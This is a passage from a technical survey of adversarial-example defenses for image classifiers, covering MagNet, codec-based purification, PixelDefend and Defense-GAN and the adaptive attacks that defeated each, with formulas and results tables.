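Finally, they gave the finished images to the defender's MagNet. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had to receive a particular wrong label chosen at random. Compared with attacks on an undefended classifier, the average perturbation's Euclidean length rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average was 50% larger but still within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

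The attack did not need BPDA, because an autoencoder is an ordinary neural network and backpropagation computes Jᵀg through it exactly as it does through the classifier. The detectors' scores are also differentiable. Only the final yes-or-no decision is not, and the third term of the loss replaces it with a smooth penalty. MagNet relied on keeping its weights secret, not on obfuscating its gradients. This secrecy gave little protection because autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task behave alike. Summing over 32 of them works like EOT, with the attacker's own autoencoders taking the place of the defender's random draws.

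Carlini and Wagner broke a similar purifier, APE-GAN, in the same paper. APE-GAN trains a GAN's generator to turn adversarial images into clean ones, using examples made with the fast gradient sign method. An existing attack on the combined network succeeded every time. The adversarial images differed from the originals by 4.3 on average and the "cleaned" ones by 5.8, so the purifier amplified the perturbation. Gu and Rigazio's results had suggested this behavior.

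### Attacks that ignore MagNet

MagNet's remaining claim was that it stopped attackers who did not know it was there. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the elastic-net attack, which adds a term β‖x′ − x‖₁ to the Carlini–Wagner objective. After each gradient step, the algorithm returns any pixel value that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks every other change by β. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

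Lu and colleagues made elastic-net adversarial images against the classifier without MagNet, then passed them to MagNet. About 90% of them succeeded on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. However, the elastic-net images had larger Euclidean distortions than the Carlini–Wagner images.

In *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), Hsu, Lu and colleagues give the accuracy at each confidence level. The following figures, in percent, are for CIFAR-10:

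| Confidence κ | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | Elastic-net (ℓ1 and ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| 40 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| 60 | 89.6 | 71.7 |
| 80 | 97.3 | 90.4 |

Both columns dip between the range the reformer handles and the range the detectors handle, and the dip is much deeper with the ℓ1 term. The ℓ2 column is also far below the 80% minimum that Meng reported. Lu and colleagues had to train their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original results, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns.

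Strengthening MagNet helped only partly. MagNet had used no Jensen-Shannon detectors on MNIST. When Lu and colleagues added two, the elastic-net attack's best success rate fell from 90% to 56%. Larger autoencoders, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3, made MagNet more robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the elastic-net attack's success rate from 80% to 94%. Hsu and colleagues added a detector based on mutual information, which raised accuracy by up to 32 points on MNIST and by less than 4 on CIFAR-10.

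### Image compression as a purifier

A recent version of the idea uses image codecs, programs that compress and restore images. A learned codec is an autoencoder that rounds the numbers in its internal representation so they take fewer bits to store. Compression discards detail that people hardly notice, so it may also discard an adversarial perturbation.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with JPEG and two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, on ten easily recognized classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a budget of 8/255, a standard classifier had 96% to 98% accuracy against an attack that ignored the codec. Accuracy was between 20% and 29% when the attack used gradients through the codec.

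The same four researchers later found in *Keep It Real* that compressing an image several times in a row had seemed to solve the problem because it obfuscated the gradients. In their earlier result, accuracy was above 90% after five rounds of JPEG, even when the attack used gradients through every round. Against 50 rounds on the full ImageNet task, PGD left 67.9% accuracy when it used gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it used the gradient through a single round.

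JPEG does little better as a purifier for AI agents. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on 60 web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the JPEG step and 8.3% under an adaptive attack with BPDA.

### Which codecs resisted attack

*Keep It Real* compares codecs by what they were built to optimize. Some, such as JPEG, ELIC and Hyperprior, are designed for low distortion, meaning that each pixel of the restored image should be close to the original. This tends to produce blur at high compression. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that restored images as a group should be hard to tell from natural photographs. HiFiC uses a GAN's discriminator for this, and when the exact texture of a tree's leaves has been lost, it generates a plausible one. Two newer codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have a setting that controls how realistic the same network's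 output is.

The researchers attacked every codec except MRIC in several ways, including PGD with gradients through the codec, identity BPDA, and BPDA with a learned substitute. They attacked MRIC only with PGD. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier, in percent, on clean images and under the strongest attack at 8/255.

| Codec | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 0.2 |
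| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 6.7 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 21.2 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 12.2 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 21.1 |

The results for Hyperprior show why several attacks were necessary. PGD with gradients through the codec left accuracy at 78.7%, as if there had been no attack, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference. Identity BPDA reduced accuracy to 3.2%, and BPDA with a learned substitute reduced it to 0.02%. PGD on the bare classifier, which ignores the codec, had already reduced accuracy to 27.2%, which was one of the warning signs.

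The best evidence that realism helps comes from comparing the low- and high-realism settings of CRDR and MRIC, since each pair of settings shares a network. Part of the advantage comes from clean accuracy, which is also higher with more realism. But of the images the classifier gets right without an attack, it still gets about 34% right under attack with high-realism CRDR and 19% with low-realism CRDR. Realism can't be the only factor, because HiFiC does worse than low-realism MRIC.

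The researchers suggest two reasons why realistic reconstructions are harder to attack. First, they contain fewer unnatural artifacts, so they are more like the images the classifier was trained on. Second, the invented detail covers up the perturbation. An attacker has to work with structures that the codec will preserve, and the successful perturbations did mostly follow object edges.

### How strong the evidence for realism is

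Most of these attacks used only ten steps of PGD, and longer attacks reduced accuracy much further. On a sample of 5,000 images at 8/255, high-realism CRDR's accuracy was 24.4% after 10 steps, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400. Low-realism CRDR fell from 8.6% to 1.5%. The high-realism setting's lead shrank from 16 points to 5, and its accuracy was still falling at 400 steps, when the test ended.

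Some gradient obfuscation probably remains as well. Around attacked images, the loss surface was about six times rougher with CRDR than with the bare classifier, whichever realism setting the researchers used. They take this consistency across settings as evidence that realism itself doesn't obfuscate gradients. But when they ran CRDR several times in a row, attacks that computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defense used were again stronger. They didn't test codecs based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because that would have taken too much computation.

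An attacker can target the codec instead of the classifier. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) looked for small perturbations that ruin the restored image, and found generative codecs, including HiFiC, among the most vulnerable. They suggest that such codecs encode the whole image together, so a small change can affect all of it. However, these codecs were also among the larger models, which were generally easier to attack. The results show that a realistic codec is not stable in general, but they don't directly contradict *Keep It Real*, where a similar attack at 8/255 left high-realism CRDR with 49% accuracy. The subject of a badly restored image may still be recognizable.

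Compression also did not help classifiers that were already robust. *Keep It Real* put the high-realism CRDR codec in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. Their accuracies ranged from 38.8% to 51.1% without the codec, and adding it lowered each one by 5 to 8 points.

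## PixelDefend: raising an image's probability pixel by pixel

MagNet evaluates an image by how badly an autoencoder reproduces it. PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues published in the same year, computes the image's probability directly with PixelCNN, a convolutional network that van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) introduced in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*. PixelDefend then cleans the image by searching for a more probable one nearby.

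### From pixels to bits per dimension

PixelCNN is an autoregressive density model. Within each pixel it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both:

p(pixel i | earlier pixels) = p(Rᵢ | earlier) · p(Gᵢ | earlier, Rᵢ) · p(Bᵢ | earlier, Rᵢ, Gᵢ)

The probability of a CIFAR-10 image is the product of 3,072 factors, each from a softmax over the 256 possible color values.

Each prediction must depend only on earlier values, so a mask sets to zero every weight that would connect a prediction to the value being predicted or a later one. This masking lets the network compute all 3,072 factors of a finished image in one pass. Generating an image is much slower because each value must be chosen before the network can predict the next.

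The product is far too small to be readable, so researchers report bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

A lower number means a more probable image. The number is also roughly how many bits per color value a compression program based on the model would need. An uncompressed image takes 8. The original PixelCNN averaged 3.14 on CIFAR-10 test images, and *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) reduced this to 2.92. Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in probability. A CIFAR-10 image with 0.01 more bits per dimension than another is about 1.8 billion times less probable.

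### Detecting attacks with a p-value

Song and colleagues turned the likelihood into a statistical test. They computed the probability of every training image, and ranked each new image among them:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than x) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an input that is at least as probable as exactly 499 of them gets a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Clean test images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their actual p-values were spread almost evenly.

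Images attacked at a budget of 8/255 did not have evenly spread p-values. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD. It was weaker on the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but the p-values for these attacks were still clearly uneven. DeepFool finds this change by approximating the classifier's decision boundary as a flat surface and stepping just across it.

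The paper reports that only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images had more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the same images after random noise of up to 8 per color value was added. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, confirmed the result for PGD with their own PixelCNN. A cutoff of 4.68 flagged 99.7% of the attacked images and 1% of the clean ones.

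### The purification algorithm

Detection leaves the image without a label. To recover one, PixelDefend looks for the image X* that solves

maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

where X is the input and ε_defend is the most that the purifier may change any color value. On CIFAR-10 Song and colleagues set it to 16. That leaves up to 33 choices for each of 3,072 values, too many combinations to search, so the algorithm settles one value at a time:

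1. Go to the next color value x, in the order PixelCNN uses.
2. List the allowed values, from x − 16 to x + 16, cut off at 0 and 255.
3. Run PixelCNN on the image as purified so far, to get the probabilities of the 256 possible values at this position.
4. Replace x with the most probable allowed value.

Suppose a pixel's red value was 113 and an attacker raised it to 120. The allowed values run from 104 to 136. Say PixelCNN gives these probabilities, with every other value below 0.04:

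| Red value | 98 | 104 | 112 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The most probable red value, 98, is outside the allowed range, so the purifier sets red to 112. This removes nearly all of the attacker's change, even though the purifier has no information about the original value. It then predicts the green value given that red is 112.

This procedure is greedy. It takes the best option at each position and never goes back, so a probable first choice can lead to improbable later ones. For example, the first of two values might be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the best second value has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B, the greedy procedure chooses A and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although starting with B would give 0.36. Purification substantially raised the probability of real attacked images,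 but they remained less probable than clean ones.

Song and colleagues also tried gradient-based optimization. They ran a standard method from 100 random starting points on each of ten attacked images, but most runs ended at a less probable image. The softmax output layer may have been part of the problem, because it treats the 256 color values as unrelated categories and the network has to learn from data that 128 is close to 127. PixelCNN++ instead predicts a smooth curve over the color scale, and Uesato and colleagues found that gradient steps did raise the likelihood with a model of that kind.

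### How far to move

The right ε_defend depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance. If ε_defend is smaller than the attacker's budget, the purifier can't undo the largest changes. If it is very large, every input turns into the same most probable image and the class is lost. With ε_defend set to 16, the purifier could reverse any change within the usual budget of 8, but it lowered a normally trained classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

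An adaptive variant tries to leave clean images unchanged by setting ε_defend to zero when the input is already probable enough (below 3.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10) and keeping it at 16 otherwise. Clean test images average 3.0 bits per dimension. Song and colleagues chose the cutoff by checking that it did not reduce accuracy against their strongest attack, and they acknowledge that this variant is no longer independent of the attack.

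### Reported accuracy, and the two headline figures

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet, a common design of image classifier, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training and defense | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Normal, PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| Adversarial (BIM) | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 |
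| Adversarial (FGSM) | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial (FGSM), adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 |

The paper's abstract says that PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. Athalye and colleagues cite 46% for the same defense at the same attack budget (ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both figures are correct, but they describe different classifiers. The 46% is for PixelDefend in front of a normally trained ResNet, while the 70% is for the adaptive variant in front of a ResNet adversarially trained with FGSM. The 32% is the best result without PixelDefend, from a ResNet trained on BIM examples. For a defense meant to protect existing classifiers, 46% is more relevant, though the result varies with the classifier. A normally trained VGG, another common design, reached 61%.

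All the attacks in the table targeted the classifier alone. PixelDefend does best against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, whose small perturbations only just cross the classifier's decision boundary and so are easy to undo.

### The attack through the purifier

Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the whole system, and gave three reasons to think the attacker would struggle. First, when they unrolled the purification into one very deep network and ran BIM on it, the gradients vanished and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. The attack also took ten hours to process 100 images. Second, the likelihood was hard to optimize by gradient descent. Third, PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so a change that raises the probability should seldom also cause a wrong label.

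The vanishing gradients are a clear example of obfuscation, and Athalye and colleagues avoided them with identity BPDA. The identity is a plausible substitute because PixelDefend changes each value by at most 16. With a budget of 0.031, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, from 95% on clean images. Each step requires one purification and no differentiation through PixelCNN. At the speed Song and colleagues report, 3.6 images per second, 100 steps would take about half a minute per image, compared with six minutes for their unrolled attack.

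Uesato and colleagues reached almost the same result, 10%, without using gradients at all. Their method, SPSA, treats the purifier and classifier as one function L that can only be evaluated. It picks a random vector v of +1s and −1s and estimates the slope along it:

g ≈ v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ

The attacker averages many such estimates and takes a step. Uesato and colleagues had replaced greedy decoding with gradient-based purification, and this version scored 75% against FGSM images made without the purifier. Two unrelated attacks on two versions of the defense reduced accuracy to 9% and 10%, which is good evidence that the fault was in the idea of purification and not in one implementation. Uesato and colleagues add that SPSA is slow against PixelDefend, so a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

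Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier with PGD adversarial training, which had 47% robust accuracy by itself, and found that the combination was no more robust. Song and colleagues had explained their own large gain by suggesting that purification leaves behind some perturbation, which an adversarially trained network tolerates. That makes sense for images made without the purifier. But an attack that includes the purifier finds perturbations that survive purification, so the classifier has to resist them alone, as it would without PixelDefend. The purifier may even make classification harder, since it can change a color value by twice the amount the classifier was trained to withstand.

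### Adversarial images with high probability

These attacks defeat the purifier, but they leave open whether adversarial images are improbable, which was the reason for building it. Uesato and colleagues tested this by adding the likelihood to the attacker's objective. PGD then minimized

(score of the true class − largest other score) + λ · (−log p(x))

so that each step moved toward a wrong label and a more probable image together. The resulting images fooled the classifier and were more probable than the clean photographs they came from. The detector that had caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images caught none of these.

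This contradicts the argument that the two goals rarely coincide. It is also a problem for the adaptive variant, which leaves an image unchanged if it is probable enough, so an attacker whose image meets that cutoff can ignore the purifier. Song and colleagues had noted that PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it.

### Unfamiliar images with high probability

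Even without an attacker, high likelihood is a poor sign that an image resembles the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. PixelCNN gave the house numbers higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images. So did a variational autoencoder and Glow, an invertible network that computes exact likelihoods. Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN (lower values mean higher likelihood). Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

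Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values are less spread out. For a bell curve with variance 1, the log-density at x is a constant minus x²/2. Data with variance 1 therefore average 0.5 below the peak, and data with variance 0.25 average only 0.125 below it, although the curve was fitted to the first set. For distributions p* (training) and q (other) with the same mean, the general approximation is

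E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr( H · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean and each Σ is a covariance matrix. If log p curves downward, the less varied data get the higher likelihood. They proved that this approximation always favors SVHN for a restricted version of Glow, and showed that fading images toward grey raises their likelihood. The proof doesn't cover PixelCNN.

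*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, which also finds the effect in PixelCNN, links it to compression.

That 2021 paper points out that a model trained on one dataset can compress images from another dataset better than images from its own. Plain, smooth images take few bits to encode, whatever they show. This also explains why the detector had looked so good. Adversarial perturbations and random noise both add fine, irregular detail, which takes many bits to encode, so low likelihood partly reflected how rough an image was.

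*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes the variance explanation. It shows that a simple linear rule can separate Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, from MNIST digits. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also easy to separate, so neither pair has one dataset lying inside the other. The paper attributes the problem mainly to how convolutional models are optimized, and finds it milder in some newer models built from dense layers. PixelDefend relies on PixelCNN, a convolutional model, so the problem affects it under either explanation.

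### Typicality and likelihood ratios

One reply is to keep the likelihood but change the test. In a standard bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away because there is so much more space at that distance. An image can therefore be too probable to be a typical sample. Song and colleagues' p-value doesn't detect this, because an image more probable than all the training images gets a p-value of 1.

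Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore reject a batch of M images if its average likelihood is unusual in either direction:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > threshold

Here H is the average of −log p over the training images, and the threshold comes from held-out images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected every batch of ten SVHN images and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But it rejected only 42% of batches of two SVHN images, and a purifier has to judge images one at a time. The test also fails when the two datasets have similar likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, for example, it rejected 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters.

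Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead try to cancel the part of the likelihood that comes from plain backgrounds. They train a second model on images in which they have replaced some of the pixel values at random, which destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. The score is the difference

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

They measure success by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095, and the ratio had 0.931.

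The ratio is sensitive to how the background model is trained. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compares four ways of perturbing that model's training images, and the AUROC on SVHN ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. With the best of the four, the AUROC fell to 0.31 when the SVHN images were brightened by 80%.

Both replies address unfamiliar datasets, and neither team tested its score on images optimized to evade it. Typicality looks especially easy to evade. Uesato and colleagues had already given adversarial images higher likelihoods than clean ones, so an attacker facing a two-sided test could aim for the average likelihood instead. An attacker can also optimize against a likelihood ratio, just as with the likelihood.

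## Defense-GAN: searching a generator for the nearest image

Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) replaces the input with an image that a GAN's generator can produce. If the generator has learned only what normal images look like, this image should contain no adversarial perturbation. It can be any distance from the input, whereas PixelDefend's only restriction on the cleaned image is how much each pixel can change.

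### The search

The defender first trains a GAN on clean images. Samangouei and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is more stable to train. To clean an image x, the purifier looks for the latent code

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes T(x) = G(z*) to the classifier. No formula gives z*, so the purifier approximates it by gradient descent. It draws a random code z₀ and repeats

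zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖²

for L steps, where η is the step size. The squared error has many local minima. A search for a handwritten 7 might settle on a code for a 9 that covers most of the same strokes, and small changes to that code would only make the match worse. The purifier therefore searches from R random starts and keeps the reconstruction closest to x.

A code contains far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the generator can't reproduce most perturbations. The search should change clean images very little, because the average distance between a real image and the nearest generator output approaches zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges. Real GANs don't reach this limit, so the search alters clean images enough to lower the classifier's accuracy on them.

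### More starts and more steps

Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect of both settings on MNIST. They made the attacked images by running FGSM on a different network, without the purifier. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is common for MNIST because most of its pixels are fully black or fully white. The first table gives accuracy, in percent, with 100 steps from each start.

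| Starts R | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.4 | 86.2 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Attacked | 53.3 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 89.6 | 94.6 |

More starts improve both rows. With a single start, the search often ends at the wrong digit even when the image is unaltered. In the next table, the number of starts stays at ten and the number of steps varies.

| Steps L | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
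|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.7 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Attacked | 79.6 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

Here clean accuracy keeps rising with more steps, but accuracy under attack peaks near 400 steps and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search also reproduces part of the perturbation. The first steps presumably fit the digit's overall shape, since it accounts for most of the squared error. Later steps can then reduce the error only by matching finer detail, including the attacker's changes. Stopping early therefore serves the same purpose as PixelDefend's limit on pixel changes. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

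The search also takes time. On one GPU, running 200 steps from each of ten starts took about 0.7 seconds per image. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps but only slightly with the number of starts, because the starts can run in parallel.

Like MagNet, Defense-GAN can reject images with a large reconstruction error. Detection improves with more steps and especially with more starts, because a poor search leaves a large error on normal images too. It works less well on small perturbations, which barely change the error.

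### The reported results

In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network on 150 images and synthetic images that the target classifier had labeled, then ran FGSM on the substitute. Across eight pairings of classifier and substitute on MNIST, accuracy ranged from 21% to 81% without a defense, 46% to 76% with MagNet, and 88% to 94% with Defense-GAN.

Defense-GAN was less accurate on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. Its accuracy there ranged from 37% to 59%, partly because of the budget of 0.3, which Samangouei and colleagues say makes these pictures hard even for people to classify. When they reduced the budget to 0.1, accuracy with one classifier rose from 51% to 88%.

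The white-box tests used FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random first step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack against the whole system. The attacker even had the random starting codes. Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 92% and 99%. On gender classification of face photographs from the CelebA dataset, accuracy was 91% to 93% under both versions of FGSM for most classifiers and 75% to 82% under Carlini–Wagner.

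These figures show two of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The first is that FGSM did more damage as a black-box attack than as a white-box attack, for all four classifiers on both datasets. With the same budget and purifier settings, one Fashion-MNIST classifier kept 88% accuracy against the white-box attack but 48% or 59% against the black-box attack, depending on the substitute model. The second is that the Carlini–Wagner attack often failed, although it had no limit on perturbation size. Athalye and colleagues noticed this and concluded that differentiating through the search had broken the gradient.

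### Why unrolling the search fails

Samangouei and colleagues had presented the difficulty of this computation as a strength. The classifier and the generator together form an ordinary network that is easy to differentiate. The attacker also needs to know how z* changes when x changes, and that depends on every step of the search. Write Dₖ for the matrix of derivatives of zₖ with respect to x. Differentiating the update rule gives

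Dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ) · Dₖ + 2η · Aₖᵀ

where Hₖ contains the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the code and Aₖ is the generator's Jacobian at zₖ. An attacker who unrolls 200 steps multiplies up to 200 matrices of the form I − ηH. Where the squared error curves downward, H has negative eigenvalues, so the matrix stretches some directions and the product can explode. In other directions it can shrink toward zero.

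As further evidence, they reported that one classifier had 94.7% accuracy under FGSM when the purifier used 25 steps and 98.8% when it used 200. They concluded that longer searches are more robust to gradient attacks. But the MNIST results for another classifier show that clean accuracy also depends on the number of steps, so part of the gain may come from better reconstructions. More steps also make the attack's gradient a longer product of matrices, which could have made the gradient worse without removing any adversarial examples.

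### Adversarial images on the generator's own output set

Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the idea would work if the search were perfect. A perfect search would return any generator output unchanged, so they used the change of variables described earlier, with the generator as h, and minimized

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c balances the two terms. They started from the code whose image was nearest to x and ran 50,000 steps of gradient descent, which took less than a minute per image.

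The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a purifier. Both figures are Euclidean lengths divided by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore have made the attacker increase the average length of the perturbation from about 1.5 to about 2.1, and would have given no other protection.

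This result concerns any defense that projects images onto the data manifold. The generator learns which images look like digits, but not where the classifier's decision boundary between 4s and 9s lies. If that boundary passes close to a real digit and the generator can produce images just across it, projection may not move an adversarial image back. Uesato and colleagues had found something similar for PixelDefend when they produced adversarial images to which PixelCNN assigned higher probability than the clean ones.

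These images failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose search is only approximate. They lay just across the classifier's decision boundary, so a small error in the search could move them back across it. Athalye and colleagues then used identity BPDA with a penalty on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and reduced accuracy to 55% at a distortion of 0.0051.

BPDA probably worked less well here than against PixelDefend because the search removes the part of each attack step that the generator cannot reproduce, while that part still counts toward the perturbation's length. Carlini presented completely breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge in his ICML 2018 talk on the paper.

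### Allowing for the search's errors

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the challenge by returning to images that the generator can produce and allowing for the errors of the search. Their attack maximizes

E over τ of [ M( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ ) ]   subject to   ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

M is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the true one. τ is Gaussian noise, which the attack scales to a fixed length σ. The noise represents the unknown error that the search will make. At each step the attacker averages the gradient over 100 noise samples, as in EOT, and does not have to run Defense-GAN's search.

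A one-dimensional case shows why this works. Suppose the generator's images lie along a line, the original is at 1.7 and the classifier's label changes at 2.0. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation stops at 2.01. If the search can be off by 0.05 in either direction, it returns an image between 1.96 and 2.06, and the classifier often recovers the correct label. Averaging over noise of size 0.05 moves the attacker to about 2.06, where every image the search might return is past 2.0, and increases the perturbation from 0.31 to 0.36.

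To keep the image within the budget, Jalal and colleagues weight the constraint and adjust the weight as the attack runs, so that the penalty grows whenever the image is too far from x. They start from the code whose generated image is nearest to x, restart several times and keep the best result.

Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of Defense-GAN on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The first used Athalye and colleagues' setting of 20,000 steps from each start, and accuracy fell to 3% with σ = 0.5. The second used Samangouei and colleagues' settings of 200 steps and ten starts. Two runs of this shorter search on the same image can give quite different reconstructions, so the attack needed more noise. Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

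The short search was slightly more robust than the long one, which fits the explanation that the protection came from unpredictable output. A less exact projection makes the purifier's output harder to predict, but this does little to hinder an attacker who plans for the variation.

### How large the budget was

Multiplying 0.0051 by 784 gives a Euclidean length of about 4.0. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length can turn 16 pixels from black to white, or change all 784 by 0.14. It is nearly three times the average of 1.45 that Athalye and colleagues needed to fool the undefended classifier. A typical MNIST image has a length of roughly 9, measured from an all-black image, so an attacker limited to 4.0 can still change a digit by more than 40% of its length.

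The attack therefore doesn't show that tiny perturbations defeat Defense-GAN. But the original tests let each pixel change by up to 0.3, which allows a perturbation of length up to 8.4, and measured white-box accuracy above 90% on MNIST. The successful attack's perturbations are much shorter than 8.4, although they may change individual pixels by more than 0.3.

Athalye and colleagues give 0.0051 as the maximum distortion of their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues describe it as the average distortion of those attacks and say they imposed it as a maximum on their own. Either way, the later attack was allowed no more distortion than the earlier one, so the drop from 55% to 3% comes from the attack method.

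### The overpowered attack

Jalal and colleagues developed this attack from a more general one. They consider a simplified defense called Invert-and-Classify, which uses gradient descent to find the generator output nearest the input. It rejects the input if the distance between the two is η or more, and otherwise classifies the generator output. Defense-GAN with its detector is essentially the same defense.

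Suppose an attacker changes an accepted image x into another accepted image x′ at a distance of at most ε, and the two receive different labels. Let G(z) and G(z′) be their reconstructions. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never more than the length of a detour, so

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η

Every successful attack on Invert-and-Classify thus leaves behind a pair of generated images that are at most 2η + ε apart and that the classifier labels differently. The overpowered attack searches for such pairs directly:

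maximize over z and z′ the difference between f(G(z)) and f(G(z′)),   subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

The name reflects the powers of this attacker, who doesn't have to start from a given photograph and in effect also chooses which codes the purifier's search returns. If even this attacker could not find a pair with different labels, no real attack on the defense could succeed, however badly gradient descent performed.

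Finding a pair of generated images does not give the attacker an adversarial example, because there may be no real image near the pair. To attack Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues had to fix x and search for a single code whose generated image was near it. The guarantee also requires finding the true maximum, and gradient descent can miss pairs that exist.

They ran the overpowered attack on a CelebA gender classifier with a distance limit of about 1.6. About 93% of the pairs were close enough to be valid, and 57% of those received different labels. Many pairs differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. But none of these images changed the output of the complete system with its real search, for the same reason that the first images on the generator's output set failed against Defense-GAN.

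### Training on pairs of codes

Since cleaning could not remove these pairs, Jalal and colleagues used them to train the classifier. Their Robust Manifold Defense minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary training loss and the largest difference that the overpowered attack can find. For training, they widen the distance limit to 2η + 2ε, because a real image is within η of some generator output but a perturbed image that no detector has screened may be as far as η + ε from one, which adds ε to the detour.

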